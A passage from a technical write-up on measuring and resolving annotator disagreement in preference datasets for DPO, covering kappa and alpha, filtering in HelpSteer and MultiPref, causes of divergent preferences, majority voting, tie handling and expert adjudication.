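Very different datasets can share a kappa of 0.4. Suppose annotators must choose A or B, both answers are equally common overall, and a share $p$ of all possible annotators prefers A on a given pair. Two annotators picked at random then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and kappa is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the pairs. Kappa is about 0.4 if every pair divides people 82 to 18. It is also 0.4 if everyone agrees on 40 percent of the pairs and the other 60 percent divide people evenly. A large enough panel would find a real majority on every pair in the first dataset, but the labels on the evenly divided pairs in the second would be arbitrary. Developers should therefore look at the distribution of vote splits as well as kappa.

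### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a scale of preference strength, scores of 2 and 3 are much closer than scores of −3 and 3, so dataset builders often use the quadratic-weighted form:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two annotators' scores}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}.$$

If the average squared gap between two judges' scores is 2 and chance would give 5, the weighted kappa is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Scores of −3 and 3 add 36 to the observed total of squared gaps, while scores of −1 and 1 add 4.

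This weighting has a drawback for DPO. It adds 4 for scores of 1 and 3, which favour the same response, and also for scores of −1 and 1, which favour opposite responses. The standard DPO record keeps only the winner, so a developer should also calculate plain kappa on the winners. If the scale has no 0, some software counts steps along the list of options and treats −1 and 1 as neighbours, which makes their disagreement look even smaller.

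Krippendorff's alpha, which *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists among the most used agreement measures, works with any number of annotators, with missing judgments and with any measure of distance between answers. It compares the average disagreement within items, $D_o$, with the average disagreement between judgments picked at random from the whole dataset, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

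In the example of 100 pairs, the two annotators made 200 judgments, 100 in favor of each response. Two judgments picked at random differ with probability 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.5025, so alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5025 = 0.403, almost the same as kappa.

Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely judged the same sets of items. This isn't a strong reason, since Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing judgments. When annotators change from pair to pair, kappa compares two votes on each pair rather than two people.

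### How filtering changes kappa

A published kappa often describes only the votes that remain after filtering. All the values below use quadratic weights.

| Dataset | Votes included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | all | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences derived from ratings | all | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | all | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | without outlying votes and pairs with widely spread votes | 0.843 |
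| HelpSteer2-Preference | also without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | without outlying votes and disputed pairs | 0.890 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that filtering alone can raise kappa, because its three kappa values come from a single round of annotation. The team kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those votes were more than two points apart. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, although nobody had changed a judgment. Dropping another 22 percent of pairs, whose votes averaged close to 0, raised it to 0.878.

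The team concluded that removing outlying votes effectively improves agreement, but part of the improvement is automatic. If five annotators chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three of their votes would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would make every pair unanimous and give a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller on a six-point scale, and pairs with only three votes have none to remove, but it still raises kappa. Filtering may well remove mistakes too, but a higher kappa doesn't prove that it has.

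The kappa for helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during annotation and to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. Some of the increase probably reflects better work, since Wang and colleagues had clarified the guidelines for unclear prompts and other edge cases. However, they also kept only the three closest votes, and Scale AI removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, a check that excludes people with steady minority preferences as well as careless annotators. By the end, the two groups had excluded about half of all annotations.

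Filtering explains only part of the gap between MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets, because their tasks, scales, prompts and annotators also differ. MultiPref allowed ties and HelpSteer3-Preference did not, while the 0.389 for HelpSteer2 comes from subtracting two separate ratings. Even before filtering, kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference. By this rough comparison, filtering accounts for nearly two-thirds of the distance from 0.268 to 0.878. Wang and colleagues credit the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. Developers should publish kappa before and after each filtering step, with the number of votes and pairs removed.

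### How often preferences diverge

For *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Michael Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one preference was more than slight. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

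By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, including pairs left out of the public HelpSteer2 release. Although divergence was rarer in HelpSteer2, annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 15 percent of all its pairs, compared with 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs.

The number of votes affects these shares. If every annotator has a 20 percent chance of dissenting, three annotators will split on 48 percent of pairs and four will split on 59 percent. MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 an average of 3.4, so the extra votes may explain some of the difference between 39 and 24 percent.

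### The ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
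| Format | lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | refusing because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | answering or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
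| Errors | how much a mistake in a response matters | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it shows a database command line and asks what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. In another pair, the user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. HelpSteer2 probably has no disputes over safety because its annotators flagged unsafe content.

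Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and viewpoints cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75 percent of them. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error. But the "errors" category in Zhang's taxonomy covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or considered less serious. The taxonomy has no category for careless clicks, so it can't show how common they are.

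Naming the cause of a disagreement takes judgment. Three of the researchers separately labeled the causes of 50 new pairs from each dataset. When they counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. The samples are also small. If the true share of a cause is 20 percent, an estimate from 100 pairs could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 28 percent.

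Zhang and colleagues also looked for causes only in diverging pairs, with no comparison group. Two models often write answers of different lengths, and such differences may be just as common where everyone agrees. The 38 and 44 percent for verbosity therefore show how often length is a plausible explanation for disagreement, not how often it causes it. Coding an equal number of unanimous pairs in the same way would help settle the question. The votes also don't show whether someone who preferred the shorter answer would do so again.

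### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before combining them. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The team looked for similar behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

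The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Similarity had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms.

"Similar" is a loose term in both datasets. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Participants scored the responses, so in the other pairs they may have given different scores because the responses differed. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model.

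The paper's appendix also counts 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, 55 percent of them inconsistent. The main text reports 20 percent and does not explain the difference. The larger count may include the answers from different models that a participant scored for a single opening prompt. In that case, much of the inconsistency would come from people rating some models above others.

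The 44 strictest cases are the most convincing. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same correct answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for others to find, at 89 and 15. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 contradictions involved content nobody would have a real preference about, and that 14 came from judgments formed on the spot. They started from contradictions and did not report how many identical cases received consistent scores, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. Participants also scored several answers together, so a reply's score may have depended on the answers shown beside it.

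The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. A single researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected one prompt to seem more harmful in the other four. The 36 percent inconsistency rate covers all seven pairs, so it includes some differences that were correct by the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

The equivalent pairs give a fairer estimate. People's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5 percent of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24 percent for two differently worded requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

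Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful, and nothing in people's backgrounds or attitudes predicted their consistency well. But the consistency measure starts from how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, so someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones may seem less consistent than someone who rates them all as severe. The result shows that filtering annotators can change labels, but not that the new labels are better.

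### Repeating some of the pairs

Xu and colleagues define annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or misunderstood instructions, and separate them from legitimate variation. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A developer can combine three kinds of evidence to separate errors from disagreement caused by ambiguous prompts, differences of taste or conflicts of values.

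| Likely cause | When the same person judges again | Justifications | Where dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | the vote often changes | a claim about the response is false | a few annotators on many pairs, or hard pairs |
| Ambiguity | the vote may change with the reading | annotators describe different requests | the same pairs, whoever judges them |
| Taste | the vote usually stays | annotators notice the same things but value them differently | the same annotators, across topics |
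| Value conflict | the vote usually stays | annotators appeal to harm, fairness or freedom | groups of annotators on particular subjects |

To see whether dissent is noise, a developer can send some pairs back to the same people and compare how often annotators contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another. Let $p_i$ be the chance that annotator $i$ chooses response A on a given pair, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. Annotator $i$ gives two different answers with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, while two annotators picked at random disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The difference is

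$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{average of } 2p_i(1-p_i) = 2\,\text{Var}(p_i).$$

If all annotators have the same leaning and their votes differ only by chance, the variance is 0, and annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If instead different annotators disagree on 30 percent of pairs, as in the earlier example, and annotators who judge the same pairs again change their answers on 15 percent, then half of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators. The other half would appear even if one person did all the judging.

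Measuring how often people repeat their own answers takes few extra judgments. If they do so about 85 percent of the time, 400 repeated judgments estimate the rate to within 3.5 points, and 400 is about 1 percent of MultiPref's judgments. The developer should wait long enough for people to forget their first answers before asking again, and should swap the order of the responses. Without the swap, someone who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent.

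In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators rated some images again after five months. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 between different people. So individuals did have stable differences, but some of the variation between people came from individuals rating the same image differently at different times.

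The comparison fails if people change their standards between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. In that round they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.678) more than either agreed with their own first scores, so the formula would give an impossible negative variance. They may have learned a common standard by then, in which case their early inconsistency came from unsettled standards rather than random clicking.

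### Reading the justifications

Annotators' reasons can show causes of disagreement that their votes alone don't. If someone rejects a response for giving the wrong date, but the date is right, the vote is a mistake. If one annotator thinks the user wanted a short answer and another thinks the user wanted a tutorial, the prompt is ambiguous. If one calls a long answer thorough and another calls it tiresome, they differ in taste.

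Asking annotators to review their reasons helps separate errors from real disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items by judging whether one sentence followed from another, and wrote an explanation for each label. They later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. If an annotator no longer accepted any of their own explanations for a label, that label counted as an error. On average, 1.50 labels per item passed the annotators' own review, and 1.28 passed review by their peers. Some variation therefore remained after both checks, though the items had been chosen because people had disagreed about them before. In a preference dataset, a developer could return each disputed vote and its justification to the annotator who gave it, without showing how others had voted.

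Peer review removes more labels, but the peers may be rejecting views they don't share. It is safer to let annotators withdraw their own votes and use peer review only for claims that someone can check.

### Testing whether dissent follows the annotator or the pair

A developer can start with each annotator's dissent rate, the share of their votes that go against the majority of the other votes on the pair. Chance alone makes these rates vary. If everyone's true rate were 20 percent, annotators with 200 judgments each, roughly the average in MultiPref, would mostly fall between 14 and 26 percent. With 25 judgments each, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the range would be about 4 to 36 percent, and few annotators would stand out.

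A judge who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may have unusual taste. To tell which, the developer can look for a pattern in half of the judge's votes, such as choosing shorter answers or rejecting refusals, and then check whether it predicts the judge's dissent in the other half. If the judge was clicking at random, the pattern won't hold up.

Disagreement can also come from the pair being judged. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) distinguishes hard items, on which skilled annotators make fewer mistakes, from ambiguous ones, on which everyone is equally likely to err. MultiPref allows this comparison because two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. If the experts agree and the crowdworkers split, the pair is probably hard. If both groups split, it is more likely ambiguous or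 a matter of preference.

Disagreement can also depend on the combination of annotator and pair. For example, the same annotators may agree with each other on refusals but not on recipes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model that separates item difficulty, annotator tendencies and the interaction between the two. In its case study, stable differences between annotators and consistent patterns of agreement among them explained much of the disagreement. Random error around a single truth would not produce these patterns.

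One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods. Suppose four annotators split 2 to 2 and vote the same way when asked again, with two citing cruelty and the other two saying that the model should answer the question. If those last two also favour compliance on other prompts about harm, the split is almost certainly a conflict of values, and a fifth annotator would only break the tie.

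### Where the procedure fails

The repeat test cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can be consistent while judging a different quality. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but clearer guidelines might remove it, and the developer would have to interview annotators to find out. Mistakes that every annotator makes are even harder to find, because the labels are unanimous and the pairs are never flagged as disputed.

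A person can score the same reply differently without making an error. In PRISM, one person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have had both reactions. Discarding such votes would remove the judgments of people who see two sides of a question, probably most often on controversial prompts.

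Justifications have limits too. People may think of a reason only after choosing, and the wording required in HelpSteer3-Preference made annotators phrase matters of taste as statements about the response. Disagreement over many pairs also has more than one cause, so a vote can combine a factual mistake with a real preference for brevity.

The main limit is the amount of data. Three to five votes can't establish the cause of a split on one pair, and most annotators judge too few pairs for a developer to learn their tastes. Estimates are more reliable for whole categories of prompts, such as coding questions or requests that some models refuse, so a developer can use them to choose an aggregation rule for each category.

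## Majority voting, averaging and discarding disputed pairs

The simplest aggregation rule marks the response with more votes as preferred. Some developers also average the votes when annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, and discard the pairs on which annotators disagree most. All of these steps treat a dissenting vote as a mistake, so they work well when dissent comes from annotator error.

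### Why a majority beats one annotator

Suppose that one of two responses is better, that each annotator picks it 70 percent of the time, and that one annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Three annotators produce the right label if all three choose correctly or exactly two do:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If annotators judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of seven 87 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each annotator is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of five 32 percent.

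Adding a fourth annotator to a group of three does not improve accuracy if a coin toss breaks ties. When each annotator is right 70 percent of the time, four votes give a correct majority 65 percent of the time and a 2–2 split 26 percent of the time. Winning half of those splits raises the total to 78 percent, the same as with three annotators. Better annotators help more than extra ones. Three who are each right 80 percent of the time give a correct majority 90 percent of the time, more often than five who are each right 70 percent of the time.

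The vote split shows how far to trust a particular label. With five annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time, the splits look like this:

| Vote split | Share of pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

Opposing votes cancel, so a 3–2 label is only as reliable as a single annotator's vote. Nearly half of the pairs have 3–2 labels, and the DPO loss gives them the same weight as unanimous ones.

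### When annotators share a mistake

Adding annotators corrects individual mistakes but not mistakes that most annotators share. Suppose that on one pair in five the worse response is longer and more confident, and only 30 percent of annotators choose correctly. On the other pairs, 80 percent do. The average annotator is then right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three 76 percent, and a majority of five 79 percent. As the panel grows, accuracy approaches 80 percent, because a very large panel gets almost every misleading pair wrong and almost every other pair right.

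The order in which annotators read the responses may cause a shared error of this kind. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that the overall verdict favoured the second response on 41.6 percent of pairs and the first on 36.5 percent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. If the order is the cause, it biases all the annotators of a pair in the same direction. A developer can prevent this by showing the pair in reverse order to half of them. Habits that annotators pick up from the same guidelines or vendor are harder to correct.

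### When there is no right answer

If the choice is a matter of taste, the same arithmetic applies, but the majority vote only shows which preference was more common among the annotators who judged the pair. Suppose 55 percent of the target population prefers a short answer and 45 percent a long one. A majority of three annotators chosen at random picks the short answer 57 percent of the time, and a majority of five picks it 59 percent of the time. About two times in five, then, the vote goes to the answer that the smaller group in the population prefers.

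If 55 percent of people prefer the short answer and 45 percent prefer the long one, a majority vote would need around 270 annotators per pair to identify the larger group 95 percent of the time. Even then, the label would record only that more people preferred the short answer. The other 45 percent would not be wrong, but the DPO record would still mark the long answer as the one to avoid.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference combines its votes

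The HelpSteer3-Preference rule uses averaging and discarding together. Wang and colleagues process the three to five votes on each pair, in which negative scores favour response 1 and positive scores response 2, as follows:

1. Remove the pair if any annotator answered that neither response is valid.
2. Keep the three votes that are closest to one another.
3. Remove the pair if the highest and lowest of those three differ by more than 2.
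4. Average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number.

The rule comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, where the team dropped the "neither response is valid" votes but could still keep the pair. These examples show how the current version works:

| Votes | Three closest | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 (response 2 is better) |
| −2, 1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 | 4 | not used | discarded |
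| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 (tie) |
| −3, −3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (response 2 is slightly better) |

In the top two rows, one annotator clearly prefers response 1. That dissent removes the pair when there are three annotators, but if a fourth agrees with the majority, the pair stays in the dataset with no trace of the dissent. Whether a disputed pair is discarded therefore depends partly on how many people judged it.

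The rule also ensures that if a pair has a non-zero score, its three retained votes all favor the same response. The scale has no 0, so three votes that include both negative and positive numbers can have a spread of 2 or less only if they are all −1 or 1. Their average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0. For pairs with a non-zero score, averaging therefore determines only the strength of the preference.

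In the last row, two annotators thought response 1 much better, and three thought response 2 slightly better. Response 2 wins under both a simple majority and the HelpSteer3 rule, but the average of all five votes is −0.6, which favours response 1. Averaging gives strong opinions more weight, which makes sense if a 3 means the same thing to every annotator. The firm and hedged scores from NVIDIA's two annotation vendors suggest that it may not.

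Wang and colleagues discard pairs with a wide spread on the grounds that either the task was too subjective or some annotators missed something important. The rule therefore removes pairs on which people legitimately differ along with pairs that were poorly annotated, and doesn't distinguish between them. Outsiders can't undo the second step either, because the released records, according to NVIDIA, contain individual scores from at most three annotators per pair.

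The average strength can be useful in training. On HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its strength from 1 to 3, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger pairs. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 without the weights. Standard DPO does not use preference strength.

### What happens to ties

Ties are common under this rule, making up 22 percent of the 9,125 HelpSteer2-Preference pairs that passed the spread test. Wang and colleagues excluded them from training, which left 7,118 pairs, about 70 percent of those annotated. A score of 0 means that annotators split 2 to 1 with slight preferences, or evenly in the few cases with only two usable votes. The form didn't let them rate the responses as equal. The team also found that 7.4 percent of pairs had a score of 0 although the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings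 differed by at least a point.

The public release of HelpSteer3-Preference includes ties, which Wang and colleagues left out when they trained their reward models, so anyone using the data for DPO has to decide what to do with them. NeMo RL, NVIDIA's open-source training library, supports the dataset by default. When a pair is tied (a score of 0), its loader copies response 1 into both the chosen and rejected fields and logs a warning that the better response is unknown (NVIDIA, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, 2025).

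Such a pair can't teach the model anything. Write $y_1$ for response 1. The margin is

$$z = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_1)\big] = 0,$$

whatever the model's weights are, so the loss is always $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(0)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The tied pairs still take up computing time and distort the reported loss. If 22 percent of pairs are ties and the rest have an average loss of 0.30, the training log will show 0.39. Averaging over the batch also shrinks the useful gradient by 22 percent, as if the developer had chosen a slightly lower learning rate.

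These tied pairs can become harmful if NeMo RL adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, because that term directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The term's weight is 0 by default, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*, but the example command in NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* sets it to 0.1. With that setting and this loader, every tied pair trains the model to write response 1, which is in the chosen field only because it came first. Removing ties before loading the data avoids the problem.

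Ignoring a tie doesn't teach the model that the two responses are equally good. To teach that, a developer could include the pair twice, with each response preferred once. The two gradients cancel only when the margin is 0, so training would pull the model back to the reference model's relative odds whenever it began to favour one response.

### A test with model evaluators

The HelpSteer3 rule filters by agreement, but NVIDIA did not publish a comparison with the same data unfiltered. Two studies from the summer of 2026 made such comparisons. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small set of responses on which several evaluators agree can replace a large preference dataset. The evaluators were all copies of one language model, Qwen3-8B, and no people labeled the data.

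The team had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, 54,236 in total. One copy of Qwen scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, another for factual accuracy and a third for conciseness. A fourth checked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from every score. The team labelled a response desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and undesirable if all were 4 or lower, provided the variance of the three scores was below 2.5. Only 1,871 responses (3.45 percent) received either label.

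Because the evaluators were answering different questions, their agreement shows that a response is good on all three counts or bad on all three, whereas a 3–0 vote shows that three people reached the same verdict on a single question.

Yao and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, which needs each response marked good or bad instead of pairs. For DPO, they could use only prompts that had both a desirable and an undesirable response, which left 742 pairs. MT-Bench, the main test, has 80 conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10.

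| Training data for the Mistral model | Size | Method | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | none | 7.41 |
| Random responses | 1,871 | KTO | 7.10 |
| Score thresholds only, no variance limit | 4,297 | KTO | 7.24 |
| Full filter | 1,871 | KTO | 7.50 |
| Pairs from the full filter | 742 pairs | DPO | 7.35 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 10,000 pairs | DPO | 7.08 |

The model trained on the filtered responses scored 0.40 higher than one trained on a random set of the same size, but only 0.09 higher than the starting model. DPO did better with the 742 filtered pairs than with 10,000 ordinary ones, but both versions scored below the starting model. The filtered pairs also came from the model's own responses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. The filtered KTO model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness evaluator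 penalized long derivations. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 7.85 before training and 7.80 after the same procedure.

Other results favour the filter. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in selecting the data, both preferred the Mistral model trained on the filtered data to one trained on 10,000 pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO. On 129 new prompts, the first model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 to 24 percentage points. Replacing Qwen with other evaluators or changing the instructions altered 15 to 29 percent of the selected examples, but MT-Bench scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48.

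That stability is hard to reconcile with another result. Without the flaw-finding copy of Qwen, the filter accepted 2,043 responses and the model scored 7.24. Removing 172 of those responses apparently added 0.26 points, while replacing several hundred made almost no difference. The paper also reports, puzzlingly, that the variance limit removed more than half of the responses that met the thresholds. Three whole-number scores between 7 and 10 can exceed a variance of 2.5 only in patterns such as 7, 10 and 10, and only under the sample variance formula. The study is reasonable evidence that careful selection can beat random selection, but it offers little guidance on how many human votes should agree.

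### A test with human votes

The main dataset in *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) is EXIST 2023, which contains 6,920 English and Spanish social media posts. Six human annotators marked each post as sexist or not sexist. The team made a preference pair from each of 5,536 training posts, with the majority's answer (yes or no) as the chosen response and the opposite answer as the rejected one. The annotators all agreed on about a third of the pairs and split 3–3 on 12 percent.

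The researchers ranked the pairs mostly by agreement, with a small contribution from a language model's word probabilities, and trained GPT-4o with DPO on different portions. They tested each version on 692 other posts and averaged its F1 score over the two answers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Pairs used to train GPT-4o | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
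| All pairs | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Half with the highest ranking | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Top 30 percent, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Only 3–3 splits | 665 | 0.653 |

The unanimous pairs matched the full dataset with 70 percent less data. But a random half also matched it, within the margin of error, so the saving was possible mostly because a yes-or-no task needs only a few thousand examples. Shihan Wang and colleagues made five comparisons of ranked and random selections of equal size, across three models and two datasets, and found no significant difference in any. Counting the high-agreement pairs twice gave 0.826, which was not significantly better either.

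With only 554 pairs, choosing only unanimous pairs could hurt. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.512 on random unanimous pairs and 0.543 on random pairs from the whole pool, while a Qwen model of the same size showed almost no difference (0.528 and 0.533). When the researchers kept the original mix of vote splits and ranked pairs only within each split, the drop on Llama disappeared, but the result was no better than random selection.

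The researchers also replaced each majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator. This changed 17 percent of the labels in the random selection, but F1 fell by only 1.7 points out of 100 on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, so a good deal of scattered label noise did little harm to DPO in this task. Training only on 3–3 splits took GPT-4o below its starting score, but both small models scored slightly higher after training on the 3–3 pairs than after training on 554 unanimous ones.

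The results for the small models need caution because they depend heavily on how readily a model answers "yes". Adjusting the threshold for "yes" on the untrained Llama model gave 0.604, better than DPO on the full dataset (0.596). The task is also much narrower than answering open-ended requests, since the only possible responses are two one-word answers. The test counts the majority's answer as correct, so it can't reward a model for learning that people disagree.

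### What filtering gains and what it removes

If three annotators are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, keeping only the unanimous pairs raises the share of correct labels from 78 percent under majority voting to 93 percent. It also discards 63 percent of the data. This can be worthwhile if the developer has plenty of pairs, and a smaller dataset takes less compute to train on. Wrong labels are also especially harmful in DPO, where the gradient weight $\sigma(-z)$ is largest on the pairs the model fits worst.

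Keeping only unanimous pairs does not remove the mistakes that annotators share. In the earlier example, where one pair in five misleads most annotators, the unanimous labels are only 85 percent correct. More than nine in ten of the errors come from the misleading pairs, so they reward the same fault. Filtering removes separate errors, which partly cancel during training, as the Utrecht experiment with random votes suggests, but it leaves shared errors, which do not cancel.

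Filtering also changes which requests the dataset covers. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts are about a subject that divides people evenly, such as how cautious to be with risky advice, and that on every other pair 95 percent of people prefer the same response. Three annotators vote unanimously on 25 percent of the divided pairs and 86 percent of the others. If only unanimous pairs are kept, the contested subject falls from 20 percent of the data to 7 percent.

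Some contested pairs survive the filter because three judges from an evenly divided population happened to agree, so the labels are random but look like a firm consensus. If the population leans 60 to 40, 77 percent of the surviving labels match the larger group's preference, compared with 65 percent under a majority vote of three. The filter therefore strengthens the majority's lead while hiding the disagreement, which disadvantages people with the minority view. For requests whose pairs are all discarded, the model has to extrapolate from the uncontested requests.

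The Utrecht results show that keeping contested pairs with majority labels does not solve this problem. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, excluding the one trained only on 3–3 splits, were right 91 to 94 percent of the time on test posts where at least five of the six annotators agreed. On posts that split 3–3 or 4–2, they were right 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent before fine-tuning. A bare majority is a weak standard for those posts in both the training and test data.

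No single cut-off suits every dataset. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which removes inattentive users instead of disputed pairs before DPO, found that the best threshold varied with the mix of users, since a low one let in careless votes and a high one left too little data. A developer can train on data filtered at several thresholds and compare each result with training on a random subset of the same size, which shows whether the filter or the amount of data made the difference. Counting the pairs removed from each topic will show whether the filter is removing mistakes across the dataset or stripping out particular kinds of request.

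## Expert panels and adjudication

A developer can pay an expert to judge a disputed pair instead of discarding it or accepting the majority's choice. This helps when experts notice something that other annotators miss. But experts are expensive and also disagree with each other, so the developer has to decide which pairs to send them and how to handle their disagreements.

### Three ways to use experts

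In the simplest arrangement, several experts judge every pair independently, and the developer combines their votes as with any other annotators. Wang and colleagues did this for the STEM and Code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference.

A cheaper arrangement is adjudication, in which experts judge only the pairs that ordinary annotators dispute:

1. Ordinary annotators vote independently.
2. The developer applies a trigger, a rule fixed in advance for which pairs go to an expert.
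3. The expert reads the prompt and both responses and chooses one, preferably before seeing the earlier votes.
4. The expert's choice becomes the consensus label, or the developer drops the pair if the expert can't decide.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records. A senior haematologist reviewed the questions on which they did not agree, using the same records and cut-off date. If the haematologist also abstained, the researchers excluded the question.

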